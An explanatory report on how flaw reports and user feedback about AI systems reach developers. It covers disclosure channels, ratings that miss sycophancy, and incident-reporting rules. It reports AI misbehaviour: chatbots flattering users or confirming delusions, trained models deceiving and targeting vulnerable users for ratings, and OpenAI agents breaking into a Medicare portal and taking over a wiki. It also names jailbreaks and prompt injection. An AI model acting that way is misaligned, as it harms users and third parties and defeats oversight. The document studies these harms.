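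If the report gets through all this, it reaches triage, where staff decide what kind of problem it describes, how urgent it is and who should deal with it. Recipients said they need to know at this stage whether the flaw is already public, since that affects how quickly they have to act. Only CERT's and Google's forms include a question about this.

Longpre and several others had reached a similar view of the whole system in a 2025 paper on third-party flaw disclosure. Third parties here are people who neither work for the developer nor are under contract to it. *FLARE-AI* cites the paper for the judgement that AI flaw reporting is neither streamlined nor interoperable. It also draws on the paper's broad definition of a flaw, which covers undesirable effects as well as security weaknesses.

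### Why security channels fit model behaviour badly

Many AI companies receive outside reports through channels first designed for software security. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found no reporting channel at 96 of them, or 36%. About 40% ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports of flaws. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI problems in their policies.

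Those that did were much more willing to accept some problems than others. The table shows how many times companies put each kind of problem in or out of scope.

| Problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in what the model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules) | 3 | 8 |
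| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Companies exclude these problems partly because security engineers usually ask whether an attacker can harm somebody else. Google noted that a jailbreak affects only "a user's own session". In the pharmacy case, a parent trusts the chatbot's answer, and no attacker or stolen data is involved. Eight companies excluded problems with too little demonstrable impact, and seven excluded problems where the model was behaving as expected.

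OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behaviour do not suit a bug bounty, because they are not separate faults that engineers can fix directly. The argument has some merit, since a company that paid for every false statement its chatbot made would spend a lot without making the next one less likely. But Anthropic extended its bounty to jailbreaks, so companies evidently disagree about how widely the argument applies.

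Eight companies, including OpenAI, have another form or address for reporting problems that are out of scope for payment. Piao and colleagues suggest that researchers should find out which department receives these reports. If they go to a support desk, they may need several more hand-offs before they reach anyone who can retrain a model.

A company may also fix AI vulnerabilities that its policy does not mention. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had fixed some even though its policy did not mention them. The counts in the table therefore reflect what companies tell researchers to expect, and some companies are probably more accommodating in practice.

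A second difficulty is that a model can answer the same question differently each time. Five companies excluded problems that nobody can reproduce, which is sensible for most software. But suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives the wrong dose in 1 of every 20 attempts. Someone who tries it five times has a 77% chance of seeing only correct answers, and would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake. A busy team may well have closed the report by then. With a million users, the same error rate would be very serious.

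Longpre and colleagues add that a model has no clear line between a normal state and an exploited one, whereas an intruder has either got into a database or hasn't. Users often cannot tell which version of a model they are using, so a correct report about last week's version can look wrong when someone checks it on this week's.

Finally, the company that receives the report may not control the model. AI problems were mentioned in the policies of 48% of model providers, compared with 17% of other AI companies. The pharmacy is therefore less likely than its supplier to have a suitable channel, although users see the pharmacy's name, not the supplier's. When Shane Jones took his findings about Copilot Designer to Microsoft, its deployer, the company advised him to report them to OpenAI.

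Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved companies in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26%, and misinformation for another 15%. These are largely problems that companies tend to exclude. The database's press bias weakens the comparison, since newspapers are much more likely to report an offensive chatbot than a security hole that a company fixed quietly. The comparison still suggests that the channels with the clearest rules cover only part of what goes wrong.

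### Scores for feedback and incident reporting

Some groups score developers on how open they are about these channels. The most detailed scores come from Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published that December. They scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, seven of which concern monitoring after release. These cover whether the company:

- runs a public bug bounty that includes the model
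- has a clear process for outsiders to disclose flaws
- says whether it would take legal action against good-faith researchers
- discloses major security incidents
- discloses incidents of misuse
- coordinates with governments after release
- gives users a way to send feedback, and publishes a summary of what they say.

The average score was 43%, or about three of the seven criteria. IBM met all seven and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, met six. OpenAI and AI21 Labs met five, Amazon and Anthropic four, Google and Mistral three, and Meta two. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none.

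The scores measure what companies disclose, which depends partly on how much effort they put into the index. The seven companies that submitted their own reports averaged 65% on monitoring. Wan and colleagues searched for public information on the other six themselves, and these averaged 17%. Companies with good channels may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about them, or filling it in may raise the score, or both. Scores on the whole index rose by an average of almost 10 points out of 100 after companies saw their first results and had a chance to respond.

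Researchers can also reach opposite conclusions about the same companies. Wan and colleagues scored OpenAI one point above Anthropic on monitoring because of their indicator for a public bug bounty. Yet Piao and colleagues put Anthropic among the nine companies that most actively invite reports about AI, and OpenAI among those with only a side channel for them. The results probably differ because Wan and colleagues gave credit only for public programmes, and Anthropic's bounty for model safety was invitation-only.

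None of the 100 indicators measures whether a person harmed by a model can obtain redress. Wan and colleagues introduced the monitoring indicators in 2025, so there is no trend to report for them. The index is not wholly independent of the *FLARE-AI* survey, because the two papers share five authors.

More recent ratings are less specific. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on information sharing, with grades from B+ to D-. Three companies received a B- or better, and the other six a D+ or worse. Each grade combines ten indicators, so it does not show how well a company handles incident reports. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers assigned the grades, relying mainly on public material and a survey that only five companies completed.

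The longer version, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), credits Meta with bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks. This improves somewhat on Meta's poor result in the transparency index, but such bounties would not help the researcher reporting the wrong dose.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, rated developers' progress between 2025 and 2026. It found that the leading companies had made moderate progress on reporting incidents and policy violations, and that the rest had made limited progress. It rated both groups' progress on sharing user feedback as moderate. The ratings measure change, so a company could make moderate progress from a very low starting point. The coalition also says that the public still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are.

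### How long developers take to respond

There seem to be no systematic public figures on how soon developers acknowledge researchers' reports of flaws, how often they accept or refuse them, or how long fixes take. Developers and bug bounty platforms may well have these figures.

Piao and colleagues found commitments about response times in 65% of the policies that mentioned AI and 31% of those that didn't. Some companies gave a fixed limit, such as 90 days, while others said only that they would reply as soon as possible. Nobody has checked whether companies kept these commitments, and a company can meet a one-week deadline for replying by sending an automatic message.

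Surveys of forms and opinions are good evidence about barriers at intake. A reader can check whether a form accepts anonymous reports, and an expert who struggled to find the right address can reliably report that difficulty. But a form does not show how many reports are passed on at each hand-off or how long a fix takes, and both are inputs to the model of reporting delay. A team could ignore the reports it receives through an excellent form, or one conscientious engineer could check an otherwise neglected email address every morning.

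Longpre and colleagues cite a 2010 study of ordinary software, which found that disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up the release of patches. In earlier research, people who hunt for software bugs repeatedly complained about slow replies, arguments over severity and a lack of explanation. Researchers who report model behaviour probably have similar complaints, but nobody seems to have asked enough of them to be sure.

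Piao and colleagues describe a case in which a group led by Boucher reported the same weakness to the makers of several commercial language systems. The group received little response, and most of the companies had not fixed the weakness at that time. This is only one report about one kind of flaw.

Without a reply, a researcher would struggle to find out what a developer did about her report. She could ask the chatbot the same question again, but if it now gave the right dose, the developer might have acted on her report, replaced the model for another reason, or done nothing, since the chatbot already answered correctly 19 times in 20.

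## Experiments and usage data on what users report

Users rarely report harmful responses that they like, so a developer would rarely hear about them even if it read every report on the day it arrived. The model of reporting delay left this out. Experiments and usage data give some idea of how users rate such responses.

### Experiments on flattery

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how flattery affects people who ask a chatbot for advice. They began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but eleven leading models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

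Three experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot set up either to approve or to disapprove. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so differences between the groups are very likely due to the replies.

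The table shows how much difference approval made, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to apologise or make amends | Rating of the reply's quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
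| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Half of the participants who had received approval apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the dispute, compared with three-quarters of the others. Yet participants rated the approving replies higher, trusted their source more and were more inclined to use it again. They often described the approving chatbot as "objective" or "fair". A developer with only these ratings, and none from the person who was owed an apology, would conclude that the approving version was better.

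The comparison was rather extreme, though. According to a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the disapproving chatbot in the live chats had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts in which nobody knew who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise, and right to give a low mark to a chatbot that condemned them. The imagined disputes partly avoid this problem, because the forum's readers had already given a verdict.

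The experiments also had no neutral version of the chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. A chatbot that gently asked about the other person's side might have scored as well as the flattering one. The experiments show that people can give higher ratings to answers that serve them worse, but they don't show that an honest chatbot has to be unpopular.

### Ratings of Claude conversations

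In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025, looking for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could lead someone to hold false beliefs (reality distortion), make moral judgements that are not really their own (value judgement distortion), or act against their values (action distortion).

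A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three. On a test set that people had also graded, the larger model's grade was within one level of theirs more than 95% of the time. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, since grading a moderate case as mild would still meet it.

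The researchers applied the same grading to 563,612 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and November 2025, about 80% of them with a thumbs-up. The table combines the two sets of results, using the frequencies in Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Kind of distortion | Example of a severe case | Frequency of severe cases | Thumbs-up rate, moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate, signs that the distortion had happened |
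|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement | A user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Action | A user hands over many decisions to Claude | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Severe cases occurred in 1 in 1,300 conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day in a service with 100 million conversations a day. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

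The last column of the table suggests that ratings work for harms that users recognise, but not for false beliefs, which users don't know are false. Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted for them, regretted it and came back to say so, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs of such regret got worse ratings than average. Users who had come to believe an elaborate conspiracy theory mostly went on believing it, and rated the conversation well.

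Overall ratings also did not reflect a change during 2025. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose, particularly after May, but the monthly thumbs-up rate stayed between 81% and 84% from April to October. The researchers could not say why the share rose, and one possibility is that different people had started sending ratings. The flagged conversations never reached 10% of the sample, so even if users had hated them, the overall rate would have dropped by only a few points.

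These data are observational, so the flattery may not have caused the good ratings. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subject areas, so it is unlikely to arise only because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones. People who want reassurance may give generous ratings whatever Claude tells them, but this is less likely to be the full explanation because Cheng and colleagues assigned replies at random in their experiments.

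Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and outsiders can't easily check the data. Anthropic has, however, piloted a programme in which three outside institutions ran their own studies of how people use Claude. The finding is somewhat more credible because it is unflattering to Anthropic's product.

### How many conversations get a rating

Most users never click thumbs up or thumbs down. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), users of Cider Chat, an assistant for programmers, rated only about 200 answers, or 0.6% of the total, and only 2% of conversations included a rating. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports a much higher figure, 19% of conversations, for BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta put online in 2022. Its visitors had probably come to try out an experiment, while the programmers were using Cider Chat for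 work.

Users who gave a BlenderBot 3 message a thumbs-down could choose a reason from a menu. They mostly marked messages as nonsense (1.04% of the chatbot's messages) or off topic (0.85%), and marked only 0.1% as inappropriate. The menu had no option for an answer that was too agreeable, though a user who noticed one could have chosen "other".

### Follow-up messages and app reviews

Users also react in their next message, for example by thanking the chatbot or telling it to try again. In Cider Chat, about 67% of conversations could be assessed from the tone of these messages, while only 2% had a rating. The remaining third had only one message from the user, so they contained no reaction.

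How much feedback researchers find this way depends heavily on their method. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. *WildFeedback* (2024) reports it in about 12.8% of 148,715 multi-turn conversations from the same collection. Of the conversations with feedback, 13,582 contained dissatisfaction and 5,447 satisfaction, whereas users' ratings of Claude were about 80% positive. The products and users differ, but people may be more willing to ask for a correction than to click a thumbs-down.

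The signs of dissatisfaction in *WildFeedback* include requests for revision, factual errors, missing detail and poor style. Nearly all of these mean that the user did not get what they wanted, so a user who wanted to be told that their partner was to blame, and was told so, has nothing to correct. Even a clear reaction can be hard to classify. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives the example of a message that counted as both positive and negative because the user praised an answer and also asked the chatbot to continue from step 17.

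App reviews have a similar bias towards obvious faults. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) studied 210,840 Google Play reviews of Character AI, an app for talking to invented characters. The negative reviews were mainly about technical problems, though some mentioned psychological effects or addiction. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) looked at reviews of five companion apps, and performance problems were again the most common complaint. Users easily notice when an app keeps crashing, and they can leave a bad review to ask for help.

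Reviews can nonetheless reveal serious harm. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examines reviews of Replika, a companion chatbot, in which users complained of unwanted sexual messages. In 21 of these reviews, the users said they were minors. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) classified excerpts from Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit and counted 772 instances, or 7.4%, involving substance abuse or self-harm. Users choose which conversations to post, so these figures are weak evidence of how common such messages are.

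| Signal | Harms it catches well | Harms it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Nonsense, off-topic answers, advice that the user already regrets | Flattery, and false beliefs that the user still holds |
| Follow-up messages | Mistakes, missing detail, ignored requests | Harm in one-message conversations, or that the user discovers later |
| App reviews | Crashes, unwanted sexual content, unpopular updates | Harm that makes people like the app more |
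| Automatic grading of conversations | Patterns that the developer has defined in advance | Unfamiliar harms, and most of what happens after the conversation |

### How a signal can be mostly right and still mislead

Users' ratings are often accurate. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that crowdworkers who checked them agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. But ratings that are right most of the time can still be misleading about one kind of harm.

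In a hypothetical set of 10,000 conversations rated by users, the chatbot harmfully flattered the user in 100. Users liked 80% of the harmless conversations and 90% of the harmful ones.

| Hypothetical conversations | Positive rating | Negative rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 7,920 | 1,980 | 9,900 |
| Total | 8,010 | 1,990 | 10,000 |

If the developer treats a negative rating as a sign of harm and a positive one as a sign of no harm, it will classify 7,930 conversations (79%) correctly, almost entirely because harmless conversations are so common. Only 1 in 199 negatively rated conversations is harmful, compared with 1 in 89 positively rated ones and 1 in 100 overall. A team that starts with the negatively rated conversations will therefore find the flattery more slowly than a team that reads conversations at random.

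Fixing the problem won't raise the developer's ratings, either. If harmless answers replace the flattering ones and users like them at the usual rate of 80%, overall approval falls from 80.1% to 80%.

The same method works well for a harm that users dislike. If the chatbot had insulted 100 people and 90 of them had given it a thumbs-down, 1 in 23 of the negatively rated conversations would contain an insult. Catching such harms could easily make a team too confident in its ratings.

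### Training on users' reactions

Researchers had evidence before the 2025 GPT-4o update that training on users' reactions could make a chatbot worse in some ways. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) used signals such as whether a user replied and how long the conversation lasted to improve a chatbot's answers. Several of these signals improved the answers overall, but those that favoured replies or long conversations tended to make the chatbot more controversial or unfriendly, possibly because provocative messages get responses. A signal that combined length with signs of joy cut the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

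In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive these users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. At that rate, a reviewer who read 20 conversations with different users would have a 67% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. Real people are less predictable than simulated ones, so the study shows that this behavior can occur but doesn't establish how often it does.

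The GPT-4o update the following spring was at least consistent with these warnings, although OpenAI had changed other things besides adding thumbs ratings.

Developers often train on less direct signals than clicks. One common method uses a preference model, a program that learns from people's choices to predict which answer they would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They invented 360 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, generated 32 answers to each with Claude, and used the preference model to select the top-rated answer from larger and larger groups. If the model had favoured disempowering answers, their share of the selected answers would have risen as the groups grew.

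The share changed little. The preference model therefore did better than the raw ratings would suggest, but it did not correct the problem. The conversations were artificial and the program that graded the answers was inconsistent, so a small effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

### Ratings combined with other measures

Developers can use other measures alongside user ratings, which helps if those measures can detect what the ratings miss. A study of ChatGPT's use, quoted in National Review, found that users rated answers more highly when they were asking for information or advice, and a program that estimates satisfaction showed the same pattern. This agreement supports using the ratings to measure satisfaction, but both measures could be wrong about flattery in the same way.

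Automatically grading the conversations themselves is a more useful addition to user ratings. In the hypothetical example, suppose a classifier flags 80% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 151 of the positively rated conversations, and reviewers who read those would find 72 cases of flattery. Reading all 1,990 negatively rated conversations would turn up only 10. A high rating on a harmful conversation is useful because it shows which harms users will not report. The developer still has to know what to look for, and both the ratings and the classifier could miss a new kind of harm that people enjoy.

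It is less clear how far the experiments on flattery apply to everyday use. Participants were paid to have one short conversation, and they said what they intended to do about a conflict, not what they later did. Someone who uses a chatbot every day might grow tired of the flattery or come to depend on it. Participants also had to rate the replies, whereas users of Cider Chat rated 2% of conversations. If most flattered users never leave a rating, flattery would do little to distort a model's training through ratings, but the developer would not hear about the harm from those users either.

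## Changes recommended and required

If users give high ratings to answers that harm them, a developer needs other ways to find out about the harm. Companies, researchers and governments have proposed many changes since 2025, usually soon after an incident. Outsiders can check what a company promised, but often can't tell whether it kept the promise. There is also very little evidence on whether the changes work. The table lists the main changes that no law requires.

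| Change | Prompted by | Fault it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch | GPT-4o update | Misread | Promised by OpenAI in May 2025 |
| Volunteers try some models before launch | GPT-4o update | Missing | Promised by OpenAI in May 2025 |
| Any employee can flag an incident for disclosure | Agent incidents | Filtered | In use; six reports in September 2026 |
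| Real-time monitoring of models in training tests | Agent incidents | Missing, delayed | In place, according to OpenAI |
| Publication of de-identified results | Health-care risk score | Missing | Recommended only |
| One report to several recipients (FLARE-AI) | Survey of reporting forms | Missing, filtered | Built; effect not measured |
| More flexible criteria for calling the police | Tumbler Ridge | Misread, unanswered | In place, according to OpenAI |
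| Better detection of banned users who return | Tumbler Ridge | Missing | Promised by OpenAI in February 2026 |

### Changes inside the developer

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track overall progress. It also promised to block launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when an A/B test looked good, and to give hands-on testing more weight.

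In April 2025 the testers' doubts had reached the people who decided on the launch, so this change was a sensible first step. However, OpenAI did not say who would make the final decision or how strong a doubt had to be to count. If the people who want to release a model also make that judgment, they can consider a tester's doubt carefully and release the model anyway.

Giving safety staff the authority to stop a release would be a stronger remedy. Suppose testers have doubts about three in every ten new versions, and only one of the three is harmful. Vetoing all three would hold up two good versions along with the harmful one. That seems reasonable if it means another week of testing, but much less so if it means abandoning months of work.

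OpenAI also planned, in some cases, an "alpha" phase in which users who opted in would comment on a model before launch. But volunteers are probably more enthusiastic about the product than most users, and might enjoy a flattering model as much as the people in the A/B test did.

OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly small. Announcements could improve feedback, because a user who knows that the model changed on Friday can report that its answers became strange that day, which helps engineers more than a general complaint.

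There seem to be no public figures on how often testers' doubts have delayed a launch since then.

A warning also has to reach people senior enough to act on it. In early September 2026 Altman met Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, and did not mention that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare portal in June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that OpenAI's Jason Kwon told the Australian parliament that Altman had not known about the breach, although others in the company had.

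A company could make this less likely by making one person responsible for each escalation and setting a deadline for them to pass it on or close it. That person then can't assume that somebody else has told the chief executive. At OpenAI, such a person might also have connected the 27 June alert with the 5 July failure before the agents reached Hugging Face.

### Disclosure and monitoring of agents

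By September 2026, OpenAI had acknowledged some agent incidents only after outsiders reported them. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI officials knew agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring but chose not to disclose the takeover. OpenAI later said it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported.

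On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of models behaving in unexpected or worrying ways. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, any employee can flag an incident. Investigators then work out what happened and whether it affected anyone outside the company. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve.

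Complex cases have no deadline, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify a third party. An outside organisation could therefore wait longer to learn of a break-in than the public waits to learn that a model hid a mistake. Senior safety and alignment leaders also decide whether a case needs further investigation, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* explains, so they can still choose not to pursue a flagged case.

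The six reports show that OpenAI has used the procedure. The oldest case dated from October 2025, so the public heard about it roughly 11 months late. OpenAI warned that the reports describe individual incidents and are not evidence of how often models misbehave.

Monitoring has probably changed more than disclosure. Kwon told the parliamentary hearing on 6 October that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training tests, with an alarm for unintended internet use. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he claimed this had let OpenAI alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. OpenAI had taken nearly twelve weeks to report the Medicare breach.

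This comparison is some of the best evidence that any of the changes works, although it comes from the company and rests on one case. The alarm also didn't prevent the hack, and it wouldn't help with chatbot conversations, where a dangerous answer involves no forbidden internet connection.

OpenAI has also searched its old records. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was using about 7,000 processors to review some 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. It had told over 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, a claim that can be checked with those organisations. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not emailed the agency responsible. Few other developers could afford a search on this scale, so it would be better to read the logs as they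 arrive.

### Reports between organisations

Based on the CAST analysis of the health-care risk score, Walsh and Schulker of the Software Engineering Institute made four recommendations. They advised bringing medical experts and diverse panels into the algorithm's design and review, having it predict a better measure of need, publishing de-identified results, and trying other ways to divide the work between the model and doctors.

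Publishing the results would improve feedback the most, because outsiders could find patterns that no single patient could see. A chatbot company could also publish how many complaints it received about each kind of harm, what share reached its engineers, and how long the fixes took. These figures would reveal little about any user, but conversations are much harder to de-identify, since someone who mentions a divorce, a rare illness and a small town may be recognisable even without a name.

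Walsh and Schulker do not report that anyone has adopted their recommendations. A risk score is also simpler to audit than a chatbot, because an analyst can compare two groups of patients using one number, while a chatbot company first has to decide what counts as a harmful answer.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a tool for reporting individual flaws. The reporter first says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it with bad intent, and whether it involves sexual images of children. The answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory, though a reporter can fill in up to 30. If the flaw involves sexual images of children, the tool directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report.

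The researcher whose pharmacy chatbot gave the wrong dose could use the tool to name all three affected models. It would suggest recipients, and she could choose from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. Each one she chose would receive the same machine-readable file. She could also download the report and send it herself. The tool does not store reports centrally, partly because a collection of unfixed flaws would be valuable to attackers.

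Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to FLARE-AI, but Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether the tool leads to more reports or quicker triage. FLARE-AI cannot make a recipient act on a report. Developers also cannot use it to meet their legal duties, because it does not prepare reports for particular regulators.

Developers also need to send warnings to the right contact when an agent has harmed someone. OpenAI emailed its Medicare warning to an inbox that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Kwon said that OpenAI's staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

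Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened next, based on documents tabled in parliament. The email arrived at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September, and staff noticed it almost 36 hours later during a daily inbox check. They confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on Saturday 19 September.

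A telephone call might have saved a day and a half, but the staff would still have had to check that OpenAI was right, so part of the delay was on the receiving side. A large developer and a government can agree on contacts in advance, but a small firm that an agent picks at random can't. Developers therefore also need a public address where a victim can ask whether an intruder was one of the developer's agents.

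### Referrals to the police

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, O'Leary wrote to the Canadian government to list the steps OpenAI was taking. Under its revised criteria, a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI refers the account. Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. OpenAI also promised to establish direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems.

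The revised criteria could catch cases that reviewers used to misjudge, and a direct contact could save time once reviewers decide to call. The contacts don't help with cases that reviewers never see, so the automated systems' thresholds may matter more. None of these steps is meant to tell the training team what ChatGPT said to the user, although O'Leary did promise to expand ChatGPT's referrals to local support services.

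Solomon requested a review of every message flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). According to Solomon, Altman said the review was already under way.

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Michael Geist argued against requiring companies to report more users to the police. He accepts that, in hindsight, a report would have been better than a ban in this case. But he thinks low standards for reporting would expose innocent users to police investigations, and that a duty on chatbot companies would presumably spread to email, text messages and stored documents. He would instead require companies to publish their standards for escalation and annual totals of their disclosures to governments and police. If those standards proved too strict, the government could develop uniform ones.

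Danielle Giansante took the opposite view in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*. She saw no reason for AI companies to set their own reporting thresholds and face no consequences when they get them wrong, since banks must report transactions that may involve money laundering and health workers have duties to report patients who pose a serious threat. She also pointed out in May that OpenAI had not yet explained how it would carry out its commitments.

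Giansante is right that a voluntary standard is weak, because a company can change it whenever it likes. The comparison with health workers is less convincing, because a doctor usually knows the patient and can ask questions, whereas a reviewer may have only a few pages of text and not know whether the user is writing a novel. Geist's proposal would reduce users' privacy only slightly, and it would let outsiders see, before anyone died, that a threshold was unusually high. But annual totals would not show whether the company had judged any particular case well. To check that, an independent examiner would have to read a sample of the cases that the company did not refer.

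### Legal duties to report incidents

Laws in the European Union, California and New York require some developers to report serious incidents to public authorities.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers providers of high-risk AI systems, including some used in medicine, recruitment and policing. It has had little effect so far, because an amending law in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. As Geist notes, the Act does not treat a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT as high-risk.

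Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for these reports. Signatories send a first report to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, then send updates and a final report.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines by the amount of computation used in training. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it largely follows the Californian law but sets a shorter deadline.

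| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Reports from the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act |
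| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable models | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | Signatories tell users and others how to report to the company |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm, death or injury from a loss of control or stolen model weights, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
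| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Largely as in California | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Apparently yes, as in California |

California law defines a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage. Most harms that chatbot users complain about are far smaller. The law does not require anyone to tell the state about a chatbot that encourages one person's suicide, gives dangerous diet advice or undresses a woman in a photograph. The public can also use the state's reporting system, but only for the same narrow class of incidents.

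These rules require companies to report incidents to the state. A regulator may pass on what it learns to other developers or to the public, but the rules do not give the victim of an incident a general right to hear from the company.

### The Medicare breach as a test

The Medicare breach gives some idea of what these deadlines would achieve. Its length is usually given as 84 days, counted from 18 June in US time to 10 September in Australian time. With both dates in Australian time, it is 83 days.

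Information Age reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The table counts each deadline from 12 August, as if every rule had been in force.

| Rule | Would it have covered the breach? | Latest date for a first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No. The agent was not a high-risk system on the EU market, and the breach was in Australia | 27 August, under the 15-day limit |
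| EU Code of Practice | Doubtful. A cyberattack can count, but the harm was small and outside the EU | 17 August |
| California, SB 53 | Almost certainly not. Nobody died or suffered injury, and the damage was not catastrophic | 27 August |
| New York, RAISE Act | Almost certainly not, for the same reasons | 15 August |
| OpenAI's own framework | Yes, but probably as a complex case | None |

So probably none of the four legal rules would have required a report. California's deception clause might apply to some agent incidents, but only if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. There is no public sign that this agent did.

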